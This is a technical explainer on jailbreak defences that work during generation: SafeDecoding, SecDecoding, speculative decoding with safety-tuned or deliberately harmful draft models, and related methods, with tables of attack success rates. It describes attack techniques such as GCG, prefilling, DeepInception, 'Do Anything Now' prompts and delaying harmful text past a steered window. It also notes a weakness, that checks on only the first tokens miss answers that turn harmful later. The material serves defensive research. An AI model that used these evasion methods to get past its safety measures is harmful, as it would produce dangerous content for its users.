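# Checking tokens for safety during generation: auxiliary models, speculative decoding and jailbreaks

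## How models generate text, how speculative decoding speeds it up, and what a jailbreak is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write their answers one small piece at a time. Developers train most of them to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers keep finding ways round that training. Some defences work while the model is writing. A second model, or a small component attached to the first, examines the pieces of text as they appear or just before, then reweights them, replaces them or ends the answer. Other defences check the user's request before the model starts, or the answer once it is complete. Checks that run during generation depend much more on how generation works, and several reuse the mechanism of speculative decoding, a technique that engineers developed purely for speed.

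### Writing one token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To produce the next token, the model reads the user's request and its own answer so far, and computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the context. A final layer, the output head, turns the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so a token with logit zᵢ gets probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, Teoh (2026) writes the calculation from hidden state to probabilities as p = softmax(Wh), where h is the hidden state and W is the output head.

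A separate, much simpler procedure then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution, top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) point out in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that all of these methods amount to standard sampling from an adjusted distribution. For greedy decoding, the adjustment sets the probability of every token except the top one to zero. A defence that shifts probability towards refusals is another such adjustment, applied at the same point.

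The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the loop until it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. It never revises earlier tokens. It conditions on the tokens in its answer exactly as it conditions on the user's words, which matters a great deal for jailbreaks.

### Drafting and verifying

Each new token requires one full pass through the network, and the next pass cannot start until that token exists. Most of each pass is spent moving the model's weights from memory to the processor, which leaves the arithmetic units partly idle. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, measured 14.1 milliseconds per token for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

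A language model can score a few tokens in about the time it takes to write one. If something else supplies a continuation of, say, four tokens, the model already has all four as input, so it can compute its own probabilities at every position in a single pass, loading the weights only once. Chen and colleagues give three reasons why this pass takes about as long as writing one token. When the draft is short, memory speed still limits the layers that multiply by the weights. The cache of earlier context, which the attention mechanism must read, does not grow with the number of drafted tokens. The time spent on communication between chips is mostly fixed delay.

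Speculative decoding, which the two groups developed independently, exploits this gap. A small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the target model, the large model whose answers users receive, scores them all in one pass. The system then applies an acceptance rule to the draft from left to right. It keeps tokens until the first rejection, replaces the rejected token and discards everything after it. If every drafted token is accepted, the system draws one extra token without running the target model again, because the same pass has also produced probabilities for the next position. With γ drafted tokens, each pass of the target model therefore yields between 1 and γ + 1 tokens. In one example from Leviathan and colleagues, a sentence of 38 tokens took nine passes of the target model.

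The acceptance rule ensures that the output follows the target model's distribution exactly. Let p(x) be the target's probability for a drafted token x and q(x) the draft model's. (Chen and colleagues swap the two letters.) The rule accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the distribution obtained by computing p − q for each token, setting negative values to zero, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

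Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with target probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and draft probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The draft model proposes A too often. The rule always keeps a drafted B or C but keeps a drafted A only five times in seven, so A comes out with its target probability, 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The rule rejects the draft token with probability 0.2 and samples a replacement. The positive part of p − q is zero for A and 0.1 for each of the others, so the replacements split evenly between B and C. This adds 0.1 to each, bringing them to their targets of 0.3 and 0.2.

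The same calculation works for any vocabulary. A token is drafted and accepted with probability min(p, q). The probability of a rejection equals the sum of the positive parts of p − q, so the redraw adds max(0, p − q) for each token. The two contributions add up to p, so the output follows the target's distribution whatever the draft model proposes. A poor draft model only wastes time. The chance of acceptance at any position is the sum of min(p, q) over the vocabulary (0.8 in the example), which falls as the two models' distributions diverge.

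Chen and colleagues add the qualification "within hardware numerics". Parallel scoring rounds numbers slightly differently, and a single changed token can alter the rest of an answer, so two runs may not match word for word. In their tests with a draft model of 4 billion parameters, Chinchilla ran 1.92 to 2.46 times faster, and its scores changed little. On a programming benchmark, it scored 47.0% with speculation and 45.1% without.

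Exact speculative decoding leaves the target model's output distribution unchanged, so it cannot make the model more dangerous. It also prevents the draft model from influencing what the answer says, so a cautious draft model does not by itself produce a cautious answer. In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that speculation by itself offers no safety guarantee, and that many existing defences either add computation or disrupt the draft-and-verify loop enough to cancel the speed gain.

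### Draft heads that ship with the model

A separate draft model takes extra work to train and serve, and its predictions may not suit the target. *Medusa* (Cai, Li et al., 2024) replaces it with extra output heads attached to the target's last hidden state. Each extra head is a single small layer. The ordinary head predicts the next token, and the extra heads predict the tokens after it. Five heads were enough, and training them with the target's weights frozen took about five hours on one GPU for a model of 7 billion parameters. EAGLE, another line of work, uses a small network that drafts one token after another from the target's internal features. The third version, *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei et al., 2025), combines features from low, middle and high layers, with reported speed-ups of up to 6.5 times.

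Medusa also offers a looser acceptance rule, which Cai and colleagues call "typical acceptance". It keeps any candidate that is not too improbable under the target model. This raises speed, but the output no longer exactly matches the target model's distribution. For that reason, Li and colleagues declined to compare against such methods under random sampling. Safety test results for the target model carry over unchanged only under the exact rule, so anyone who relies on them needs to know which rule the server applies.

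Multi-token prediction trains the drafting component as part of the model during its main training. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model drafts one additional token, which is accepted 85% to 90% of the time, and generates 1.8 times as many tokens per second. Newer models draft further ahead. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes three prediction modules whose output the main model verifies in a single pass. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that, with four speculative steps, the average accepted length is 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) offers a choice between the probabilistic acceptance rule and exact token matching.

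Google took a slightly different route with its open Gemma 4 models, releasing a set of companion drafters alongside them, as described in its *Gemma 4 Multi-Token Prediction (MTP) using Hugging Face Transformers*. Lacombe and Grootendorst (2026), announcing the drafters for Google, report a speedup of up to three times. *Speculative Decoding*, part of the documentation for the serving engine vLLM, lists built-in prediction heads, separate draft models and simple text-matching schemes as interchangeable options.

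So a team that wants to add a safety check will often already have a drafter. That drafter was trained to match the target model's predictions, or at least to predict the same text. It does not independently assess whether the text is harmful.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its safety training should have made it refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, as role-play scenarios or disguised requests. Others are found by automated search methods such as GCG, which appends a string of optimised tokens to the request. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the attacker's goal formally as finding the input that makes an answer from some harmful set as probable as possible. They also found that attacks lowered the ranking of the opening words of a refusal but left them among the model's top candidates,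 so a defence could raise their probability.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. This requires control over the text that the model treats as its own. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, and some commercial interfaces have offered it as a feature, as Anthropic did for Claude in 2024. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence in place. For example, if a check reads only the first few tokens, an adaptive attacker will try to keep those tokens innocuous.

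Jailbreaks are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge, usually another language model, counts as having produced harmful content. ASR depends on how strict the judge is, which requests the test includes and how many tries the attacker gets, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. A model can also achieve a low ASR by refusing everything, so over-refusal, which means refusing or cutting off legitimate requests, has to be reported too.

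### Why the first few tokens carry so much weight

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reason for checking an answer after it has begun. It argues that safety training mostly changes a model's behavior over the first few tokens, a condition it calls shallow safety alignment. The paper tested models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

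Those openings account for much of the model's safety. The researchers took the base version of the model, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. A base model has already learned that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can look successful while changing little beyond the opening.

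In the reverse experiment, called a prefilling attack, Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained model's answer with harmful text. Five tokens of it gave an ASR of 42.1%, ten gave 51.5%, and forty gave 57.0%. They also compared the probabilities that the safety-trained and base models assigned at each position of a harmful answer. The two models differed far more over the first few tokens than later on, so once an answer has started harmfully, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

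They attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers for training do not write a harmful paragraph and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, where a model gets rewards for its own outputs, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful beginnings from which it could learn to recover. The problem goes unnoticed because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can drive this product to zero by lowering only the first probability, which leaves the model just as likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

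Training can also teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. Success rates for prefilling attacks, which these examples resemble, fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The training helped less against GCG, whose success rate on the same set of instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test slipped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

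These experiments used small, old models, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the pattern still appears in newer work. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) looked at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers and compared a standard preference-training method with a staged version that introduces its material in a set order. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe tokens at those positions was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with the standard one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, found that even while a model continues writing a harmful answer, its internal state distinguishes that answer from harmless text more clearly as the answer gets longer, provided that one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the state at that point.

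### Where a check can intervene

A check can change the probabilities before the system picks a token. This requires access to all the logits, or at least those of the top candidates, at every step, and control of sampling. An outsider who receives only finished text from a commercial service has neither. If the adjustment combines two models, their vocabularies must also correspond, because the method adds and subtracts probabilities token by token. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) lets the smaller model come from a different family but requires the same vocabulary.

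Replacing text, called a rollback, means discarding text the model has already generated and generating again from an earlier point. The operator has to control the generation loop and hold text back until it passes the check, so that users don't see text that is later discarded. Access to logits is optional because a classifier that reads plain text can do the checking. SafeSpec, however, computes its safety score from the target model's hidden states, so it also needs access to the model's internals.

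Stopping the answer requires the least access because the operator only has to see the text as it streams and be able to end the stream. This works even when the operator can't access the model's weights or probabilities. The operator needs access to the model's internals only if the stopping signal comes from a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The drawback is lower accuracy, because a stop can't be undone. Xu and colleagues object to hard stopping because safety scores for partial text are noisy, and each false alarm ends a legitimate answer that a rollback might have saved.

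## Steering the next token with a safety-tuned second model

Using one language model to adjust another's probabilities predates jailbreak defence. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the idea in *DExperts* to make GPT-2 less toxic. They tuned one copy of the model on non-toxic public comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). At each step they added the difference between the expert's logits z⁺ and the anti-expert's logits z⁻ to the original model's logits z, giving z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where α sets the strength of the correction. This multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities for the token, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the expert and anti-expert agree on the probabilities of two tokens, the ratio between those tokens' probabilities in the original model does not change.

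The contrast reduced toxicity far more than the non-toxic expert did alone. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52% of harmless prompts. That share fell to 46% when the non-toxic expert generated the text by itself, and to 13% under the combined rule. Steering the same model with a pair of much smaller experts worked just as well (12%) but made the text less fluent. SafeDecoding and SecDecoding, two defences against jailbreaks, apply the same kind of contrast to refusals.

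### SafeDecoding step by step

SafeDecoding needs one extra model, a copy of the target model tuned to refuse. Xu and colleagues built theirs from 36 harmful queries in 18 categories. They had the target model answer each query twice and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals, so the training set held at most 72 examples. They tuned the copy in less than a minute with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

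The refusals used for training come from the target model itself because training on a public safety dataset tends to shift a model's probabilities a lot, especially for the first few tokens. The two models' top candidates then differ so much that combining them can produce ungrammatical or meaningless text.

During generation, both models receive the same text and rank candidates for the next token. The system takes the top k tokens from each ranking and raises k until the two lists share at least c tokens, with c set to 5. Only the shared tokens remain candidates. The target model, with its broad training, supplies good candidates for answering ordinary requests, and the expert supplies candidates for refusals.

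Each shared token x then gets the value

p(x) + α(p_expert(x) − p(x)),

where p is the target model's probability. With α = 0 the target's probabilities stand unchanged, and with α = 1 they give way entirely to the expert's. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, well past the expert.

Suppose a jailbreak has worked on the target model, which gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.10. The expert gives "Sure" 0.10 and "Sorry" 0.85. The rule assigns 0.80 − 0.70α to "Sure" and 0.10 + 0.75α to "Sorry", so "Sorry" becomes more likely than "Sure" when α exceeds 0.70/1.45 ≈ 0.48.

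At α = 3 the values are −1.30 for "Sure" and 2.35 for "Sorry", and neither can be a probability. Xu and colleagues write that they normalise the values to sum to one, but they don't explain how they handle negative values, which dividing by the total does not remove. This doesn't affect greedy decoding, the ordinary strategy in their tests, because only the order of the values matters there, but anyone who samples has to choose a rule for the negative values.

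One option is to set negative values to zero before rescaling, which rules out "Sure" altogether. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang et al.) restates the method and mentions a softmax as another way to rescale. A softmax makes every value positive but flattens the distribution. If the other three of the five shared tokens split the remaining probability evenly, "Sorry" gets about 76%, "Sure" 2% and the other three about 7% each, although neither model gave any of those three more than 4%. Setting negative values to zero avoids this and seems the better default.

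A strength above 1 can also make the combination refuse a request that both models would have answered on their own. For example, if the expert gives "Sure" a probability of 0.65 and "Sorry" 0.25, it would comply on its own. At α = 3, however, the combination gives "Sure" 0.35 and "Sorry" 0.55, so it refuses. This happens because the combination amplifies the change that tuning made to each token's probability. A shift towards refusal can therefore be decisive even if it was too small to change the expert's own answer.

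The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests. If tuning lowers "Sure" from 0.80 to 0.55 and raises "Sorry" from 0.05 to 0.30, the expert alone would still help the user. But the combined values are 0.05 for "Sure" and 0.80 for "Sorry", so the user gets a refusal. At this strength, the expert's probabilities therefore have to stay close to the target model's on ordinary requests, and it is not enough to check that the expert still answers them.

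SafeDecoding steers only the first two tokens (m = 2), and the target model generates the rest alone. This choice is based on the finding that the opening of an answer largely determines whether the rest complies with the request. Steering every token would make answers overly cautious and slow generation down. With two tokens, the reported slowdown was 3% to 7%.

### What the 2024 tests found

The results come from tests on an earlier generation of models. The clearest are for Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model with weak safety training. The researchers tested GCG and five other attacks. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. DeepInception places the request inside nested fictional stories, SAP30 is a ready-made set of attack prompts, and Template uses jailbreak texts that people had shared online. The table gives attack success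 rates on Vicuna from Xu and colleagues. A dash means they report no test.

| Attack | No defence | Expert as classifier | Expert answering alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 30% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 70% | 8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 8% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | – | – | 9% |
| Template | 40% | – | – | 5% |

None of the six other defences compared, which included paraphrasing the request and asking the model to examine its own output, reduced DeepInception's success rate below 88%. Llama-2-7B-Chat already resisted most of these attacks, and with SafeDecoding only PAIR still succeeded, at a rate of 4%.

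For the classifier column, the researchers used the expert to detect jailbreaks instead of to steer. It failed almost completely on DeepInception, with an ASR of 98%, compared with 0% for steering. On Llama-2 it had almost no effect on any of the attacks, partly because the model often answered the query instead of classifying it as instructed. Training on a few dozen refusals changes how a model opens its answers but doesn't teach it to label a disguised request as harmful, so a team that wants a classifier should train one for that purpose.

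Using the expert model alone stopped most attacks, but it also refused harmless requests. This lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, from 6.70 to 3.46. With SafeDecoding, Vicuna scored 6.63. Llama-2 lost slightly more with SafeDecoding, falling from 6.38 to 6.07. On Just-Eval, which marks answers out of 5, SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's average from 4.34 to 4.30 and Llama-2's from 4.45 to 4.32.

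The low success rates may understate how often attacks worked, because responses were scored with a list of phrases. An attack counted as failed if the answer contained wording such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", regardless of what followed. Xu and colleagues call it rare for the model to refuse and then comply, but they report this in 31 of 250 responses, or about one in eight. A phrase list would score those responses as safe.

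The ASR can fall much more sharply than the harmfulness of the responses, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5. For DeepInception against Guanaco, another open model of the period, SafeDecoding cut the ASR from 100% to 2%, but the average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. The two measures agree much better on Vicuna, where DeepInception's harm rating fell from 3.62 to 1.08, so the result in the table is probably real.

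Models without safety training were harder to protect. SafeDecoding amplifies a model's tendency to refuse, and Dolphin, a version of Llama-2 that its developer had tuned not to refuse, had little such tendency. To get any refusals to train on, the researchers had to give Dolphin a special instruction to reject requests. With SafeDecoding, Dolphin still complied with 66% of plain harmful requests from one benchmark, down from 90%, and with every DeepInception prompt.

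### SecDecoding and its pair of small models

SafeDecoding's expert is as large as the target model, which adds a heavy computational load when the target has 70 billion parameters. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang and colleagues tried a small expert in the same formula, using a tuned model of 1.1 billion parameters to steer Llama-2-13B-Chat. A high α made the larger model much worse at school mathematics problems, while a low α gave too little protection against prefilling attacks. The term p_expert − p contains every difference between the two models. When the expert is much smaller, most of that difference is unrelated to safety, so raising α amplifies the small model's lack of knowledge as well as its safer behavior.

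Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, get round this by taking the difference between two small models of the same size, a base model and a copy of it tuned for safety. Whatever the two have in common, including their weakness at mathematics, largely cancels out. What remains is the effect of the safety tuning, and the method adds this to the target's logits:

z_target + α_t(z_expert − z_base).

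This is the DExperts formula with the untuned small model as the anti-expert. Negative values are not a problem because the softmax comes after the addition.

The researchers also found that safety tuning raised the probability of refusal words in the first five tokens, even when the tuned model went on to comply. This supports the arithmetic above, in which a shift that doesn't change the expert's own answer can still change the combined one.

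The strength α_t changes from token to token:

α_t = α_base · (1 − e^(−βd_t)) · e^(−γ(t−1)).

Here t is the position in the answer, and d_t measures how much the two small models' probabilities differ on a fixed list of safety tokens. The list is mostly pieces of refusals ("Sorry", "cannot", "unable"), with a few words of consent such as "Sure". d_t is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, counting only listed tokens that reach a minimum probability in at least one of the two models. The published settings are α_base = 10, β = 10 and γ = 0.05.

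With these settings, the strength at the first token is about 0.95 for a total disagreement of 0.01, 6.3 for 0.1, and almost 10 for 1. The steering is therefore fairly weak on harmless requests, where the two small models assign similar probabilities, and increases sharply when they disagree. This is the method's main improvement over SafeDecoding, which uses a fixed α.

The last factor makes the steering fade with position. By token 32 it is about a fifth of its initial size, and by token 100 it is less than 1%. When α_t drops below one millionth, the system returns to ordinary decoding. This happens after roughly 320 tokens even if the two small models disagree completely, and can happen much sooner if no token on the safety list reaches the minimum probability.

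SecDecoding steers continuously only through the first few sentences of an answer, although Xu and colleagues describe it in *SafeSpec* as doing so throughout. An answer that starts innocently and turns harmful on its second page would therefore get almost no correction.

For the tests, the researchers tuned a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. They took the harmful queries from the same source as SafeDecoding and had a larger model of the same family write the refusals. They also added 18 harmless queries with the small model's own answers, so that tuning would change its responses to ordinary requests as little as possible. Three of the four target models were versions whose safety training others had removed. The table shows ASR averaged over seven attacks.

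| Target model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama3-8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama3-70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

The comparison is not entirely fair to SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from tuning its settings extensively, and its expert models seem to have been poor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, the undefended Llama3-8B model scored 64.3%. With SafeDecoding it scored 23.4%, slightly worse than guessing, so something other than caution had gone wrong. The results are better evidence that a small pair of models can steer a model about fifty times its size than that SafeDecoding cannot protect such a model.

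SecDecoding largely preserved general knowledge, with MMLU scores changing by less than two points on all four target models. It reduced truthfulness more. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, Llama3-8B fell from 51.9 to 43.2 and Llama3-70B from 66.2 to 54.4. Both tests score only the first token of the answer, where the steering is strongest, so the results may overstate the damage to longer answers.

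The safety evaluation again used a list of refusal phrases to judge answers, and it limited each answer to 32 tokens, which are the ones SecDecoding steers most strongly. An answer that opened with an apology and complied in its second paragraph would count as a success for the defence, because the evaluation would miss the later text. The list can also understate safety, since it counts a confused but harmless reply as a successful attack.

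Even by this lenient standard, a collection of real jailbreak prompts of the "Do Anything Now" type, which tell the model to play a character without rules, succeeded 28% to 44% of the time. SafeDecoding did better on Qwen2-7B, where these prompts succeeded 18% of the time.

The paper also reports near-zero success rates for attacks on GPT-3.5 when SecDecoding works from the five most probable tokens returned by OpenAI's interface. However, on all five attacks, the GPT-3.5 rates are identical to those for Qwen2-7B with no defence, with SecDecoding and with two of the other defences. This suggests a copying error, so the GPT-3.5 result is best set aside.

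### Choosing the settings

The strength settings of the two methods are on different scales, so a value tuned for one doesn't carry over to the other. SafeDecoding's α multiplies differences between probabilities, which never exceed 1, while SecDecoding's multiplies differences between logits, which can be much larger. If the strength is too low, the model keeps opening its answers to attacks with "Sure" and the attack success rate (ASR) barely changes. If it is too high, the model starts refusing ordinary requests.

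In the SafeDecoding tests on Vicuna, the attack success rate fell as α rose, but levelled off once α reached about 3, so raising α further only adds risk for harmless requests. The attack success rate rose slightly when nucleus sampling allowed more candidate tokens, because harmful openings that the rule had made less likely could still be sampled by chance.

Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to detect steering that is too strong. MMLU scores barely changed when Wang and colleagues varied their settings, but a test that compares the probabilities of answer letters cannot detect refusals. A better check is to send several hundred harmless requests that sound dangerous, with words like "kill" or "attack" used in an innocent sense, and count the refusals with steering on and off.

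Choosing how many tokens to steer involves a similar trade-off. Steering too few lets the model apologise and then comply, as in SafeDecoding's 31 cases, and only a judge that reads the whole answer will catch this failure. Attackers can also bypass a short window easily, most directly with a prefilling attack. Steering too many tokens makes answers stilted and slow to generate.

*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) contains the only direct test of an attacker who waits until the protected early tokens have passed. It presents a related defence for servers that relax the acceptance rule of speculative decoding to gain speed, which weakens resistance to attacks faster than it reduces usefulness. The defence brings the early tokens closer to the distribution that exact decoding would give. It kept some of its benefit against an attack that delayed the harmful text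 until after those tokens, though according to the published review, the evaluation of such attacks was limited.

The second model must share the target's vocabulary, as a tuned copy of the target always does and a smaller model from the same family usually does. Wang and colleagues also used a Llama model to steer Qwen2 targets, splitting each Llama token's probability among the Qwen tokens that spell the same text. Success rates stayed below 10% on the 7B target and reached 14% on the 72B one.

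The mapping occasionally backfired when the two model families preferred different words for refusing, because the correction lowered the probability of both refusals and a harmful opening rose in the ranking. Teams that mix families should read the first few generated tokens and compare the attack success rate with and without the defence. Garbled openings or a higher rate with the defence are signs of this problem.

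Using a safety-tuned copy of the target model as the expert gives the cleanest signal but takes the most memory. One expert can sometimes serve several models. Xu and colleagues trained a Vicuna-based expert on refusals from various models, and it protected Llama-2 and Guanaco about as well as each model's own expert did.

Running the target model twice with different prompts can also steer it, without any tuning. *TERM* (2026) describes two such methods. ROSE adds a prompt that invites unsafe behaviour and suppresses the tokens that prompt makes more likely. Self-CD compares the model's probabilities with and without an emphasis on safety, and uses the difference to reduce over-refusal. These methods are quick to try, but they are limited by how well the target model responds to the prompts.

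An expert with too much safety tuning refuses harmless requests when it runs alone, so it is worth testing by itself before anyone connects it to the target. An expert that is too weak is harder to spot, because it refuses plain harmful requests and fails only on disguised ones. SecDecoding depends on a model of one or two billion parameters to react to a disguise that a model of seventy billion missed. If the small model and its tuned copy both respond to the disguised request as if it were harmless, their probabilities match, d_t stays near zero, and the target model writes what it would have written without the defence.

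## Making the draft model the safety model

Tuning the draft model to refuse harmful requests adds no safety under the exact acceptance rule. The idea is appealing because steering the target model requires running a second model beside it, and a server that uses speculative decoding already runs one.

### Why exact verification cancels the draft model's caution

Suppose a jailbreak has worked on the target model, which gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1. The safety-tuned draft model resists the attack and gives "Sure" 0.2 and "Sorry" 0.8. Speculative decoding keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the target model's probability for that token and q is the draft model's.

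The draft model proposes "Sure" 20% of the time, and the rule always keeps it because the target gives it a higher probability than the draft model does. This contributes 0.2. The draft model proposes "Sorry" 80% of the time, and the rule keeps it one time in eight (0.1/0.8), which contributes 0.1. In the remaining 70% of cases, the rule rejects "Sorry" and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q. Only "Sure" has a positive difference, so the replacement is always "Sure". The totals are 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 for "Sure" and 0.1 for "Sorry", exactly the target's own probabilities.

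Tuning the draft model harder doesn't help. If it proposes "Sorry" with a higher probability s, the rule keeps a fraction 0.1/s of those proposals, so "Sorry" is still accepted with probability s × 0.1/s = 0.1. With greedy decoding, the rule accepts only the target's top token, so it rejects every "Sorry". The extra caution also loses much of the speedup expected from drafting, because the rule accepts only 30% of drafts at this position.

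The same guarantee, which Leviathan and colleagues proved for any draft model, also keeps a malicious one from making the target's answers more harmful.

### A test at temperature zero

A proof about an algorithm doesn't rule out bugs or shortcuts in the software that implements it. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (another name for greedy decoding), Kadadekar (2026) looked for them in the serving engine vLLM by comparing answers with and without speculation. The core experiment used three pairs of small models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with targets of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Its 953 prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. Kadadekar varied the acceptance rule and the number of drafted tokens (1 to 12), collecting 16,783 samples, and then collected 48,072 more while varying the draft model, random seed,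 number format and target size.

The three targets refused 79%, 97% and 98% of requests from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, both with and without speculation. Under the strict rule, 90.7% of outputs matched the target's own byte for byte. Kadadekar attributes the other 267 to rounding, and only 10 of them changed a safety verdict. Of 27 comparisons by task, 25 passed an equivalence test with a margin of ±3 percentage points. The other two were knowledge tests on which the scores with and without speculation were identical and at the ceiling, where the statistical method fails.

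The most demanding test used a deliberately harmful draft model. Kadadekar trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama drafter on 12,800 pairs of answers with the preference labels swapped, so that it learned to favour the harmful answer. On its own, this model refused only 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary version. When it drafted for the unmodified 3-billion-parameter target, the target produced the same text as it did with the ordinary drafter in all 4,006 samples.

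The sample count makes the study look larger than it is. Half of the expansion, 24,036 samples, came from rerunning the same prompts with two random seeds. Greedy decoding uses no randomness, so the reruns produced identical text and added no independent evidence. Kadadekar acknowledges that another 4,006 samples have no baseline for comparison, because they came from a 70-billion-parameter target model that was never run without speculation.

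The statistics are also weaker than the margin suggests. With one model pair, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 7.4 to 8.3 points, more than twice the margin. It also counts a 2.7-point shift in jailbreak results after a change of number format as a pass. An equivalence test normally requires the whole confidence interval to lie within the margin, and 120 jailbreak prompts are far too few for that when the observed difference is 2.7 points. The byte-for-byte match with the harmful drafter is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these tests.

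The result covers one version of vLLM, two model families and single-turn prompts. It doesn't cover draft heads such as Medusa and EAGLE, or sampling at higher temperatures, where Kadadekar expects any leak to be strongest.

### What changes when the rule is relaxed

Kadadekar included a looser acceptance rule, but at temperature zero it barely differs from the stricter one, since both essentially require the drafted token to be the target model's top choice. The null result is therefore not evidence about servers that sample and relax the rule to gain speed.

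Suppose a rule keeps any drafted token to which the target model gives a probability of at least 5%. In the example above, it would keep every "Sorry" and every "Sure", so the output would follow the draft model and refuse 80% of the time. But if the target resists the attack, giving "Sorry" 90% and "Sure" 10%, while an ordinary draft model gives "Sure" 80%, the same rule raises the chance of compliance from 10% to 80%.

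*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) sorts relaxed rules into two families, truncation-based and collaborative. Collaborative rules combine the draft model's probabilities with the target's. In the original example, an equal blend would raise the probability of "Sorry" from 0.1 to 0.45. The paper warns that relaxation changes the output distribution without any visible sign and sometimes makes the text much worse.

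*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* found that relaxing the rule reduces security faster than it reduces usefulness. The damage extends to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of the model. An operator who relaxes the rule and checks only the quality of the answers could easily miss the damage.

A relaxed acceptance rule could let a safety-tuned draft model make the output safer, but it would also let through the draft model's mistakes unrelated to safety.

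### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) (Wang et al., 2025) deliberately lets the draft model influence the output, and varies that influence according to how often the draft and target models disagree. The draft model is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model. Wang and colleagues tuned it on the kind of examples introduced by Qi and colleagues, in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. The target model needs no tuning.

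TinyLlama drafts three tokens, and the target scores all three positions in one pass. At each position, SSD uses SafeDecoding's formula, p + α(q − p), to combine the two models' probabilities into what Wang and colleagues call the composite distribution, then picks its top token. If that token matches TinyLlama's draft, SSD moves on to the next position. Otherwise, it keeps the composite's token, discards the rest of the draft and has TinyLlama start again from there. Verification is still strict, but it compares the draft with the composite instead of the target alone.

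SSD switches between two schemes for building the composite. The intersection scheme favours usefulness and sets α to 0.3 for Llama 2 targets, so the composite is 70% of the target's probability plus 30% of TinyLlama's. In the earlier example, this gives "Sure" 0.69 and "Sorry" 0.31, so the model complies. The union scheme favours safety and sets α to 0.8, which gives "Sure" 0.34 and "Sorry" 0.66, so the model refuses.

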